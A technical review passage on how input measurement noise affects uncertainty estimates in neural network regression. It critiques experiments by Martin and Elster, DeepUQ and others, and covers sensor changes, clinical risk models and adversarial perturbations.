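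The frequentist interval has the stated coverage at every true input and, if the prior is right, the Bayesian interval has it at every reading. The Bayesian interval is also 11% narrower. A manufacturer that has to guarantee its instrument for every sample, including rare ones, has good reason to prefer the frequentist interval. A laboratory that knows its population and has one reading to interpret should normally prefer the Bayesian one.

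The choice also affects how to read published tests. In 2021, Martin and Elster ran a frequentist test of a Bayesian method. They fixed a true input, drew many readings for it, and plotted how often their intervals contained the underlying value. Their flat prior suits this test because, for a straight line, it gives the interval centred on 2x. With the matching prior, in an example like this one, the plot would have shown 88% at a true input of 2, and a reader could easily have mistaken a correct Bayesian interval for a faulty one. Ting also sets a frequentist goal for LatentNN, that predictions should be unbiased relative to the true values.

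### The 2021 experiments

Martin and Elster's 2021 paper used two functions with known answers. One was a "Mexican hat", a curve with a central peak and a dip on either side:

g(ζ) = (1 − (4ζ)²) exp(−½ (4ζ)²)

They drew 300 true inputs evenly between −1 and 1 and added normal errors to the inputs and labels. The output noise was always 0.30, and the input noise was 0.05, 0.07 or 0.10. The other function had five inputs and 100,000 data points. It was a polynomial with random coefficients, multiplied by exp(−sin(5|ζ|²)), so it oscillates faster farther from the origin.

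For each setting, they trained an errors-in-variables network and a plug-in network 20 times each, with the same architecture and a dropout rate of 0.5. The table shows how often, on average, the nominal 95% intervals contained the underlying value, and the typical prediction error measured against noisy labels.

| Function | Input noise | Coverage, errors-in-variables | Coverage, plug-in | Typical error, errors-in-variables | Typical error, plug-in |
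|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican hat | 0.05 | 97% | 90% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Mexican hat | 0.07 | 93% | 82% | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Mexican hat | 0.10 | 91% | 72% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Five inputs | 0.05 | 96% | 80% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Five inputs | 0.07 | 92% | 63% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Five inputs | 0.10 | 79% | 42% | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The prediction errors on the Mexican hat could hardly have been lower. The curve's typical slope is about 2.6, so the three levels of input noise produce errors of roughly 0.13, 0.18 and 0.26 in the underlying value. Combining these with the output noise of 0.30 gives total errors of 0.33, 0.35 and 0.40. Both networks came close to these values, so anyone comparing only prediction errors would conclude that modelling the input made no difference.

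The coverage figures differ, but the comparison is uneven because the errors-in-variables interval includes both input and parameter uncertainty, while the plug-in interval includes only parameter uncertainty. With unlimited data and an exact posterior, the plug-in interval would shrink to zero width and contain almost no underlying values. It still covered 90% in the easiest case, probably because a dropout rate of 0.5 and only 300 points made the parameter uncertainty large enough to mask most of the input error. The gap between the two columns therefore depends partly on the width of the dropout intervals.

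In Martin and Elster's plot for an input noise of 0.07, both networks failed to reproduce the peak of the hat, and their intervals covered the underlying value poorly there. The averages don't show this problem. Input noise explains part of it, because the true curve reaches 1 at the peak but averages only 0.89 over the true inputs that could have produced a reading of zero. A poor fit presumably contributed too.

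The 79% for five inputs is the least satisfactory result for the errors-in-variables network, because a 95% interval that misses about one value in five is not safe to use. Martin and Elster don't say what went wrong. The function is difficult, since at a distance of 1 from the origin an input error of 0.10 typically shifts the oscillation by about a sixth of a cycle. The network's larger prediction errors also suggest that it fitted the function less well than the plug-in network did. Modelling the input does not protect against a poor fit or a wrong noise level.

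### The later experiments

For the revised paper, Martin and Elster replaced both functions with four simpler ones, each with a single input:

| Dataset | Function | Range of true inputs | Input noise | Output noise | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ζ | −1 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 500 |
| Quadratic | ζ² | −1 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 500 |
| Cubic | ζ³ | −1 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| Sine | ζ + sin(2πζ) + sin(4πζ) | −0.2 to 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 2,000 |

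Input noise matters much more in some datasets than in others. In the linear dataset, it contributes half as much error as the output noise. The sine function has a typical slope of about 10, so an input noise of 0.04 produces an error of about 0.4, roughly forty times the output noise.

They also used nine real datasets, including ones on concrete, wine, proteins and Californian housing. All the networks had four hidden layers with dropout. They trained ten networks for each dataset and method, each on a different random 80% of the data, and tested each network on the remaining 20%.

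On all four simulated datasets, the errors-in-variables intervals contained the underlying value at a rate far closer to 95% than the plug-in intervals did, although the two kinds of network again made similar predictions. The plug-in network's parameter uncertainty was too small to account for the difference between the function's values at the reading and at the true input.

### A regression with the right formula

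The plug-in network's coverage was too low because it ignored input uncertainty, not because it fitted the data poorly. Martin and Elster tested this with a Bayesian regression that already had the right kind of formula (a straight line for the linear dataset, for example) and the correct output noise, so it had to estimate only a few coefficients. Like the plug-in network, it took the input readings as exact, and its coverage was also too low.

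The appendix probably misdescribes how this comparison was calculated. It gives the regression's uncertainty as the standard deviation of its prediction for a new *label*, which includes the output noise. In the linear dataset, this would give an interval of about ±0.39, while the reading's error shifts the underlying value by only about 0.10. Coverage would then be practically 100%, but the reported coverage was too low. An interval that included only the uncertainty of the fitted line would be about ±0.03 and cover roughly a fifth of the underlying values, which fits the reported result much better.

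Gaussian processes can have the same shortfall as neural networks. *Wasserstein-type Gaussian Process Regressions for Input Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) proves that when a Gaussian process ignores errors in its inputs, its intervals are too narrow and cover less than the stated share. The paper proposes treating each noisy input as a probability distribution instead of a point, so that a more uncertain input gives a more uncertain prediction. Intervals for labels can avoid the problem because a fitted output noise absorbs the sensor's error.

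Martin and Elster left out another useful comparison, which is to train an ordinary plug-in network and allow for the input noise only at prediction, by running the network on many inputs scattered around the reading. In the linear dataset, attenuation lowers the plug-in slope by only 3%, so this would give an interval of ±0.19 and coverage of about 95%. It would work less well for the sine function, because the plug-in network would reduce the amplitude of the faster wave by about 12%. The experiments show that a prediction has to include the input noise, but not how much is gained by including it in training, the harder part of the method.

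### Other interval levels

Coverage near 95% can also be misleading, because 95% intervals that are much too wide still have coverage only slightly above 95%. If a method overstates every standard deviation by half, its 95% intervals cover 99.7%, but its 50% intervals cover 69%. Martin and Elster therefore calculated coverage at many levels between 0 and 100%. The errors-in-variables network was substantially closer to the stated level throughout, so its success at 95% did not come merely from wider intervals.

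This is probably the most convincing result in the paper. But it is an average over the true inputs, so intervals that are too wide where the function is flat can offset ones that are too narrow where it is steep. The 2021 plot showed the coverage at each true input, which makes this kind of problem easier to see.

The good coverage is also a little surprising, because the printed algorithm uses only five possible true inputs for each reading. If the function were linear and known exactly, intervals calculated this way would cover only 82% of the underlying values. Either the spread from dropout raised the coverage, or the software draws more inputs than the printed algorithm does. Martin and Elster have published the code, including the scripts for the coverage plots, so readers could check which.

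### Why real data can't settle the matter

On the nine real datasets, Martin and Elster could compare predictions only with labels. With the output noise included, both kinds of network covered close to 95% of the labels. Without it, the errors-in-variables intervals covered more labels than the plug-in intervals, but Martin and Elster acknowledge that the correct percentage for this case is unknown.

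In the running example, the correct 95% interval for the underlying value, 1.6x ± 1.75, contains 91% of the labels. But the same data are equally consistent with a slope of 1.8 with less input noise and more output noise, in which case the correct interval would be 1.6x ± 1.24 and contain 77% of the labels. If the sensor were perfect, the interval would have no width and contain none of the labels. The laboratory can't know which percentage to aim for unless it already knows how much of the noise comes from the input.

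Scoring the whole predicted distribution of the labels, as *DnNP* did with air-quality data, doesn't help either, because every possible division of the noise in the running example gets the same score. Faller et al. applied errors-in-variables to image classification, where the prediction is a class, so there is no interval around an underlying value to check.

Adding noise to real data allows a partial test. *Quantifying the impact of Gaussian noise on aleatoric uncertainty in healthcare data* adds noise to heart disease and diabetes records and evaluates four methods, including dropout and ensembles. These records already contain measurement errors and missing values, so the researchers know how much noise they added but not the total.

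A laboratory could treat the recorded inputs as true and train a network on them. It could then use that network's predictions as the known answers for a second model, which receives the same inputs with extra noise. This would test how well the second model handles the extra noise, but it would not detect errors in the original records.

A better option is to obtain more accurate answers for some test items. If the laboratory averages sixteen labels for each item, little label error remains. A correct interval for the underlying value should then contain 95% of these averages, to the nearest percentage point. With 100 such items, the measured coverage has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so the check can detect a coverage of 82% but not one of 93%. The method assumes the label errors are independent.

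### Counting the input noise twice

The good coverage of labels hides the fact that the revised method counts the input noise twice in a label's total variance, u² + σ_y². Martin and Elster reset σ_y to a training error that already includes this noise, and u² includes it too.

In the linear dataset, the output noise has a variance of 0.04, and the input noise adds about 0.01 because the slope is 1. The prediction error on the training data therefore has a variance of about 0.05, which is also the correct total for a new label. Adding the 0.01 from the input noise again gives 0.06, which raises the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.24 and makes a nominal 95% interval cover about 97% of the labels.

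This excess is easy to miss because each test set contained only 100 points. The coverage in a single run therefore had a standard error of about 2 percentage points, as large as the excess. Averaging ten runs reduces the error, but a chart of thirteen datasets with all the points near 95% would still look normal.

The excess is larger when more of the noise comes from the input. In the running example, the revised method would give a total variance of 1.62 instead of 1.05, and its 95% intervals would cover about 98% of the labels. A rough calculation for the cubic dataset gives about 99%. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so even a large overestimate of the variance raises it only slightly. Comparing the average squared error with the average stated variance would show the mistake more clearly.

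The main result still holds because the intervals for f(ζ) do not include σ_y. To predict labels, a user can correct the total by subtracting the input's contribution from the squared training error before adding u². For the linear dataset, this gives 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, the true output variance. The 2021 version did not have this problem because the network learned σ_y together with its other parameters instead of taking it from the prediction error.

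### DeepUQ

*DeepUQ*, a 2024 study, checked the aleatoric uncertainty directly against a known value, rather than checking intervals as Martin and Elster did. It compared how input noise affects the output noise estimated by two methods that treat the input as exact.

One method was a *deep ensemble* of ten networks, each predicting a mean and a variance. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, still describes deep ensembles as the de facto gold standard, but notes that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are calibrated. Networks that predict both a mean and a variance sometimes predict a large variance instead of learning the mean. To prevent this, *DeepUQ* multiplied each example's loss by the predicted standard deviation, which gives examples with high predicted noise more influence on training.

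The other method, *deep evidential regression*, needs only one network. For each input, the network outputs four numbers that describe a probability distribution over the possible means and variances of the label. Averaging over this distribution gives a t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution. *DeepUQ* used the width of this curve as the aleatoric uncertainty.

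Both methods had to learn two tasks:

- In the line task, the network received a slope m and a position x and had to predict y = mx. There were 90,000 training examples.
- In the image task, it received a simulated picture of a galaxy, 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and had to predict the sum of the pixel values. There were 4,500 training images.

In both tasks y was spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each experiment had noise in either the labels or the inputs, at one of three levels, corresponding to a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10 in y. That makes twelve experiments for each method.

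For noise in the input, *DeepUQ* calculated the expected output uncertainty with the law of propagation of uncertainty. For the line task, this gives a standard deviation of |m|σ_x. In the image task, the errors of 1,024 pixels add up, so if they are independent, their sum has a variance of 1,024σ_x² and a standard deviation of 32σ_x. The highest noise level, 0.10, therefore corresponds to a standard deviation of only about 0.003 per pixel.

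All the estimates rose with the noise, but many were too high or too low. *DeepUQ* counted a method as calibrated if the expected value was within one standard deviation of the average prediction, with the standard deviation taken over the test set predictions. The ensemble passed seven of the twelve experiments. It passed all four line experiments with medium or high noise, and slightly overestimated the uncertainty in the two with low noise. The evidential method passed only two experiments, both with noise in the labels. It generally overestimated the uncertainty at low noise and underestimated it at medium and high noise. Both methods did worst on the image task with high input noise.

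The pass mark favors inconsistent predictions. If the correct value is 0.10, a method whose predictions average 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.06 passes, while a much more accurate method whose predictions average 0.105 with a standard deviation of 0.002 fails. The counts of seven and two are therefore a poor guide to the size of the errors.

### Was the expected value right?

The experiments with input noise have a more serious problem. When the propagation formula is applied to the sensor's error alone, it leaves out the spread of the true inputs, which is why it gave a variance of 1.00 instead of 0.80 in the running example. A network that correctly learned the smaller value would appear to underestimate the uncertainty.

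The difference is small in the line task. If y is spread evenly between 0 and 2 whatever the slope, the best possible predictions at the highest noise level have an average squared error of 0.0091, compared with 0.0100 from the formula. The error is lower because the network can rule out impossible values for readings near the ends of the range. The ensemble and the evidential method had errors of 0.0091 and 0.0092, so both were about as accurate as the noise allowed.

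In the image task, *DeepUQ* expected a standard deviation of 0.10, or a variance of 0.0100, but reports average squared errors of only 0.0047 and 0.0042 on held-out images. The real uncertainty given the noisy image must therefore have been a standard deviation of at most about 0.07 on average. A network that correctly reported this value would probably have failed the test, because its answer would have been about a third below the expected 0.10.

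The networks could do better than the formula because galaxies have a regular shape. Suppose only 100 of the 1,024 pixels contain light, and the network can identify them. It can then add up only those 100, which gives an error of 10σ_x instead of 32σ_x. The gain is smaller for a real galaxy because its light fades gradually. What the network has learned about how the images look acts as a prior for the true input.

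So the worst result in *DeepUQ* may reflect a problem with the expected value more than with the networks. At high noise, the evidential method usually gave values below the expected one, and for noisy images this was at least partly correct. This objection does not apply to label noise, where the expected value is the noise the researchers added. The evidential method also failed most of the label-noise experiments, so a problem with the expected value can't fully explain its poor record.

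A variance head will tend to overestimate the noise when there is very little of it, because its estimate includes the error from an imperfect fit. In the image experiments with a label noise of 0.01, the noise accounts for a squared error of 0.0001, but the ensemble's error was 0.0006. Most of that came from the imperfect fit.

The line task also gives an encouraging result for laboratories with very accurate labels. When the labels are exact, all the noise comes from the inputs, so the variance head of an ordinary ensemble directly estimates the uncertainty of f(ζ) without needing σ_x or a prior. These estimates passed the test at medium and high noise. But *DeepUQ* never added noise to the inputs and labels together, so it didn't test whether a network can separate the two.

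### Correcting the uncertainty afterwards

*DeepUQ* concludes that researchers should study recalibration, which means adjusting the stated uncertainties after training so that they agree with held-out data. The simplest version multiplies every uncertainty by the same factor. *CLEAR* (2025) notes that a single factor can't correct a model that understates aleatoric uncertainty and overstates epistemic uncertainty. The intervals remain too narrow where aleatoric uncertainty dominates and too wide where epistemic uncertainty does. CLEAR therefore also adjusts the ratio between the two, much as Heiss and colleagues do with their two constants.

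When the held-out labels are noisy, both approaches tune the uncertainty of a *label*. In the running example, they would correct the total from 1.62 to 1.05, which removes the double counting, but they would not show that 0.80 of the 1.05 comes from the input. To check that share, the laboratory needs held-out items with accurate reference values. With 200 of them, it could estimate the variance of f(ζ) directly from its prediction errors, to within about 10% (one standard error), and compare the result with the u² its network outputs.

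## Using the network when the input noise changes

All of these checks use readings from the sensor that supplied the training data. If the laboratory replaces that sensor, the division between input and output noise starts to affect label predictions too.

### A better sensor and a worse one

Suppose the new sensor has an error variance of 0.01 instead of 0.25, while the population, the function and the labels stay the same. Nobody retrains the plug-in network, so it still predicts 1.6x with a variance of 1.05. For a new label its error is

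y − 1.6x = 0.4ζ − 1.6ε_x + ε_y

and the average square of this is

0.16 × 1 + 2.56 × 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.44

More accurate readings have improved the predictions, but the stated variance is now more than twice what it should be, and a nominal 95% interval covers 99.8% of labels. The predictions could be better still, because the network's slope of 1.6 is too flat for the new sensor. Attenuation made that slope right for the old one. Items with a reading of 2 now have labels that average 3.96, but the network predicts 3.2.

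A model that has separated the two noises needs only the new σ_x, so the laboratory does not have to retrain it or collect new labels. The true input given the reading now has mean 0.99x and variance 0.0099, so the prediction is 1.98x. The predictive variance is about 0.04 for the underlying value and 0.29 for a label.

With a worse sensor, the plug-in network errs in the more dangerous direction. The table includes one with an error variance of 1.

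| Sensor's error variance | Plug-in prediction | Stated variance of a label | Actual squared error | Prediction with noises separated | Variance of a label, stated and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.6x | 1.05 | 0.44 | 1.98x | 0.29 |
| 0.25 (training) | 1.6x | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.6x | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.6x | 1.05 | 2.97 | 1.0x | 2.25 |

With the worst sensor, the plug-in network's 95% intervals cover only 76% of labels. The network's slope is also too steep, so its predictions change too much in response to readings that are now mostly noise.

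The separation has to be correct, however. With the old sensor, several combinations of slope and noise predicted labels equally well, and no amount of training data could choose between them. With the new sensor of variance 0.01, they no longer agree:

| Assumed slope | Assumed output variance | Prediction | Stated variance of a label | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.05 | 1.60x | 1.05 | 0.44 |
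| 1.8 | 0.65 | 1.78x | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.98x | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 2.125 | 0 | 2.10x | 0.04 | 0.30 |

A laboratory that attributed all the noise to its old sensor would make good predictions with the new one but understate their variance by a factor of about seven. It can test that assumption during the changeover by reading the same items with both sensors. If the sensors' errors are independent, the covariance of the two readings equals the variance of the true inputs, which is 1 here. Dividing the covariance of readings and labels, which is 2, by this variance gives a slope of 2.

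Martin and Elster's flat prior passes this test for the label variance but not for the uncertainty of f(ζ). With σ_x known and σ_y fitted, it gave a slope of 1.6 and an output variance of 0.41. The predicted label variance is therefore 2.56 × 0.01 + 0.41 = 0.44 for the better sensor and 2.97 for the worse one. Both equal the actual squared errors, although the prediction is still 1.6x. For f(ζ), the predicted variance with the better sensor is 0.03, but the squared error is 0.19, so the 95% intervals cover about 53% of the underlying values.

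A change in the population can harm predictions as much as a change in the sensor. If the laboratory keeps the old sensor but starts measuring items whose true inputs have a variance of 4, the correct prediction is 1.88x. A model that still uses the old prior predicts 1.6x and gives a variance of 0.80 for f(ζ), but its mean squared error is 1.28. *Transportability of Regression Calibration with External Validation Studies for Measurement Error Correction* (2026) examines when a correction estimated in one study carries over to another, and finds no difficulty if the error is Berkson-like. With Berkson error, the true input varies around the reading in the same way in every population, so there is no prior to update.

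### The same effect in medicine

Hospitals face this problem when they adopt a risk model developed with different equipment. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, simulated it for logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. They fitted each model to 2,000 patients, tested it on 2,000 others whose measurements had a different amount of error, and repeated this 10,000 times for each of 432 scenarios.

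Their main measure was the *calibration slope*, the number by which one would have to multiply the model's predictions (on the log-odds scale) to fit the new patients. A slope of 1 is ideal. In the running example the corresponding numbers are 1.98/1.6 = 1.24 for the better sensor and 1.0/1.6 = 0.63 for the worse one. Luijken and colleagues found the same pattern for models with one predictor:

| Random error in the new measurements | Calibration slope | Discrimination when developed | Discrimination in new patients |
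|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 0.38 | 0.745 | 0.655 |
| The same | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Smaller | 3.1 | 0.655 | 0.745 |

Discrimination, the chance that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher predicted risk than one who does not, rises with better measurements, as does overall accuracy. A hospital with better equipment could therefore easily be satisfied with its predictions even though the individual risks were too close to the average. Models developed and used with the same noisy measurements stayed calibrated, so the miscalibration came from the change in measurement error rather than the error itself.

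Luijken, Song and Groenwold (2022), in *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity*, turned this into a routine to follow before a model goes into practice. The researcher picks one input that clinics will measure differently, writes down how the two measurements are related, looks up plausible sizes for the difference, and simulates the consequences. Their example is a diabetes model tested with measured height and weight, where clinics might instead ask patients to report these values. In their simulations of survival data, an accuracy score that was 0.17 with unchanged measurements fell as low as −0.17 with changed ones. A negative score means the model did worse than predicting the average risk for everyone.

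The laboratory can simulate a worse sensor without knowing the true inputs. If it adds noise of variance 0.75 to its old readings, the total noise variance is 1, the same as the worse sensor's, and the squared error of the plug-in network rises from 1.05 to 2.97. It can't simulate a better sensor this way, because nobody can remove the errors from the old readings.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, do this systematically by adding normal noise to a trained network's inputs many times and recording the squared error that 95% of the trials stay below. They repeat this at increasing noise levels to get a "robustness curve". With noise on every pixel, the error on handwritten digits doubled when the noise reached 0.15 of each pixel's standard deviation. With noise on every numerical input, the error on breast cancer records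 doubled at 0.30, and on heart disease records it had not quite doubled at 1. The error of the plug-in network in the running example would double at 0.57.

They also rank their datasets by the shape of the curves after removing the scale. This ranking puts a small dataset on cancer deaths first, even though its error doubles at a noise of only 0.05. A laboratory choosing a sensor should look at the unscaled curves.

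### Giving the network the noise level

Another approach is to tell the network how noisy each reading is. If the laboratory trained a network on readings from many sensors, with each sensor's σ_x as a second input, unlimited data would teach it the right answer for every sensor:

prediction 2x/(1 + σ_x²), label variance 0.25 + 4σ_x²/(1 + σ_x²)

This is an ordinary network with a variance head, and it would not need a prior. It would also separate input noise from output noise, because the variance it predicts at σ_x = 0 is that of the output noise alone. *DnNP* allows for something similar, since its denoiser can take the noise level as an input, but its experiments on simulated curves and digits used a separate model for each noise level.

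Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, tested networks with such a second input. They used three tasks:

- *Two Moons*, a toy problem in which the network has to separate two interlocking half circles of points.
- *Fashion-MNIST*, 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories.
- A regression on a noisy version of x sin(x).

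The researchers compared an ordinary network with five approximations to a Bayesian one. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random nodes, while *DropConnect* switches off random parameters. *Flipout* learns a normal distribution for each parameter. The fourth method was an ensemble of five networks. The fifth, *DUQ*, measures how far an input lies from the typical member of each class, and the researchers left it out for the clothing pictures because it required too much computation. They trained mostly at one noise level, then raised the stated noise and checked whether the network's confidence dropped.

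On Two Moons and the clothing images, only the ensemble and Flipout became clearly less confident. The paper gives conflicting accounts of Flipout and dropout on the regression task, and only the ensemble reacts in every account. When Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich trained on five noise levels instead of one, most of the methods learned to ignore the noise input and stayed confident throughout.

The paper treats this as a failure of the methods, but the training data probably explain it. By the paper's description, the first input was the original data point with no noise added. The second was a set of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the stated standard deviation, so about half of the "standard deviations" were negative. These numbers were unrelated to any error in the data, so a network was correct to ignore them. More varied training would make it easier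 for a network to learn to do this.

The ensemble's reaction then has a different cause. At a test level of 2.0, after training at 0.2, the second input was typically ten times larger than anything the networks had seen, and separately trained networks tend to disagree about such inputs. The drop in confidence is a useful warning, but its size does not measure how much an input error would change the prediction. A proper test would add errors of the stated size to the first input during training, then compare the stated uncertainty with the actual errors at each noise level.

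### Carrying the noise through the network

*Unified Uncertainties* (2024), which Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich wrote with Ivo Pascal de Jong, compares two methods that use the noise level only when making a prediction. One samples possible inputs around the reading, as Martin and Elster do, and the other uses the gradient approximation. Either can be combined with dropout, an ensemble or another method that supplies M versions of the network. Sampling N inputs then takes N × M runs, while the gradient approximation takes about M.

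*Unified Uncertainties* tests sampling and the gradient approximation on Two Moons, with networks trained at a noise level of 0.1 and then tested at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and on a regression with x sin(x). The input's share of the uncertainty should rise with the noise. It did with sampling, but with the gradient approximation it hardly changed and the epistemic share rose instead. The paper acknowledges this drawback but also presents the result as evidence that input noise turns into epistemic uncertainty inside a network.

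A simpler explanation is that the formulas swap the two labels. They define the input's share as the variance of the means, and the epistemic share as the average of the variances. These definitions work with sampling, which gives one mean for each sampled input. The gradient approximation appears to give one mean for each version of the network instead, so the variance of the means is parameter uncertainty, and the average of the variances comes from input noise.

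In the earlier example f = θζ, the output means for the two slopes have a variance of 0.25, and the output variances caused by the input noise average 1.0625. Under the printed formulas, the "input" uncertainty would be 0.25 and the "epistemic" uncertainty 1.0625. Doubling the input variance would leave the "input" value unchanged and double the "epistemic" value, which is the pattern in the experiments.

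The paper also prefers the gradient approximation because the boundary between the two classes stays sharp under heavy noise, whereas sampling blurs it. But the approximation uses the network's prediction at the measured input, so its boundary stays the same however large the noise is. Each moon is a half circle of radius 1, and with an error of 1.0 a reading near one moon could easily belong to the other, so some blurring is correct. Part of the raggedness in the sampled boundary may still come from using too few samples.

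*Unified Uncertainties* acknowledges that it used only toy data and only normally distributed noise. It proposes collecting datasets in which the noise is known, for example from depth cameras, whose errors grow with distance. Such data would also suit the two-input network, because the noise level would vary from one reading to the next.

### Random noise and deliberate manipulation

The input errors so far have been random, but an *adversary*, someone who wants the network to be wrong, can choose them. When there are many inputs, a chosen error can change the prediction much more than a random error of the same size.

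Suppose a function adds up 100 inputs, each with an independent random error of standard deviation 0.1. The errors mostly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √100 = 1. The typical error vector has a length of √(100 × 0.1²), which is also 1. An adversary limited to a change of the same length can raise every input by 0.1. Each change is no larger than ordinary noise, but together they point along the gradient, so the output moves by 10, ten times the standard deviation due to noise. Random noise would produce a shift this large less than once in 10²² readings.

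For any linear function of d inputs with equal noise, the ratio is √d. A variance calculated from the sensor's noise therefore does not bound the effect an adversary can have, and it becomes less informative about that effect as inputs are added. The stated variance also cannot be used to detect manipulation, because the squared gradient of a linear function is the same everywhere and a manipulated input gets the same error bar as an unmanipulated one.

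Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a matching result for classification. To change a linear classifier's answer, a perturbation in a random direction has to be about √d times longer than the shortest perturbation that does so. They extended this to nonlinear classifiers whose class boundaries are not too curved, and to adversaries restricted to a random set of m directions, for whom the factor is √(d/m). An adversary who controls 1% of the directions therefore needs a perturbation about 10 times longer than the shortest one, which in a large image may still be too small for a person to see.

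*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) reports that a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs tolerated at least 15 times as much random noise as adversarial noise. Adding inputs raised the tolerance for random noise without changing the tolerance for adversarial noise. A network can therefore pass every test with random noise, including the robustness curves of Levene and Harris, and still misclassify inputs after small adversarial changes.

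Parameter uncertainty sometimes rises under attack. *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) tested attacks on a network that recognises landmines and unexploded shells. The dropout uncertainty was 0.222 for a clean image, and rose from 0.278 to 0.555 as the attacks grew stronger. But these figures come from a few example images, and an adversary can also target the uncertainty itself. In *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), a Bayesian network without defences did well on clean digits but much worse under attack. When the attacks targeted the entropy of the predictions, a network trained on attacked examples did worse than the undefended one.

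Detecting manipulation requires tests designed for it. *USAD* (2026), for instance, compares the network's internal features for incoming inputs with those for clean ones, and measures how much a little random noise changes the features of each input.

### Inputs unlike the training data

An input can also be unfamiliar without tampering. Parameter uncertainty is the relevant signal in this case, because networks that make similar predictions near the training data need not do so far from it. With a perfect sensor and 20 training points, the 95% confidence interval for the line in the running example is ±0.33 at an input of 1 and ±2.36 at an input of 10. This calculation assumes that the relationship stays straight. A neural network is not restricted to a straight line, so its parameter uncertainty should grow faster.

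The input's share does not grow in this way. With normal errors and a normal population, the true input has a variance of 0.2 whatever the reading. A reading of 10, almost nine standard deviations from the mean, gives the same variance as a reading of 0, even though a broken sensor is the most likely explanation for the 10.

Noise and unfamiliar inputs often occur together. *Uncertainty Quantification Is Indispensable for Reliable Connectome-Based Graph Learning* (2026), a review of brain-scan models, classifies head motion as a source of aleatoric uncertainty and a change of scanner as a source of epistemic uncertainty. But a new scanner may be noisier and also produce scans that differ in other ways from the training data.

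In two other studies, adding noise raised different kinds of uncertainty. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) concerns models that find an object in a picture from a sentence describing it. Epistemic uncertainty rose with every disturbance tested: random noise, covered areas, typing errors and unusual wording. *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) added noise of 2, 4 and 6% to the temperature and load measurements used to predict the ageing of insulation. The resulting increase in uncertainty was almost all aleatoric.

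The two results are compatible. Heavy noise can make a picture unlike anything in the training data, while a few per cent of noise on a temperature leaves it within the training range. Neither part can therefore be used to measure σ_x. Some methods do not separate the two parts. Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026), in *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, switch randomly between two versions of each node's activation function and measure how much the predictions vary. The variation grows both where the data are noisy and outside the training range, so a user cannot tell from a high value which of the two has happened.

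A laboratory can look for a changed sensor more directly by monitoring the variance of the readings. It was 1.25 in training, and it becomes 1.01 with the better sensor and 2 with the worse one. With 400 readings, the laboratory can estimate the variance to within about 7% (one standard error), which is enough to detect either change without any labels. A change in the population would look the same, so the next step is to measure a few reference items whose true inputs are known.
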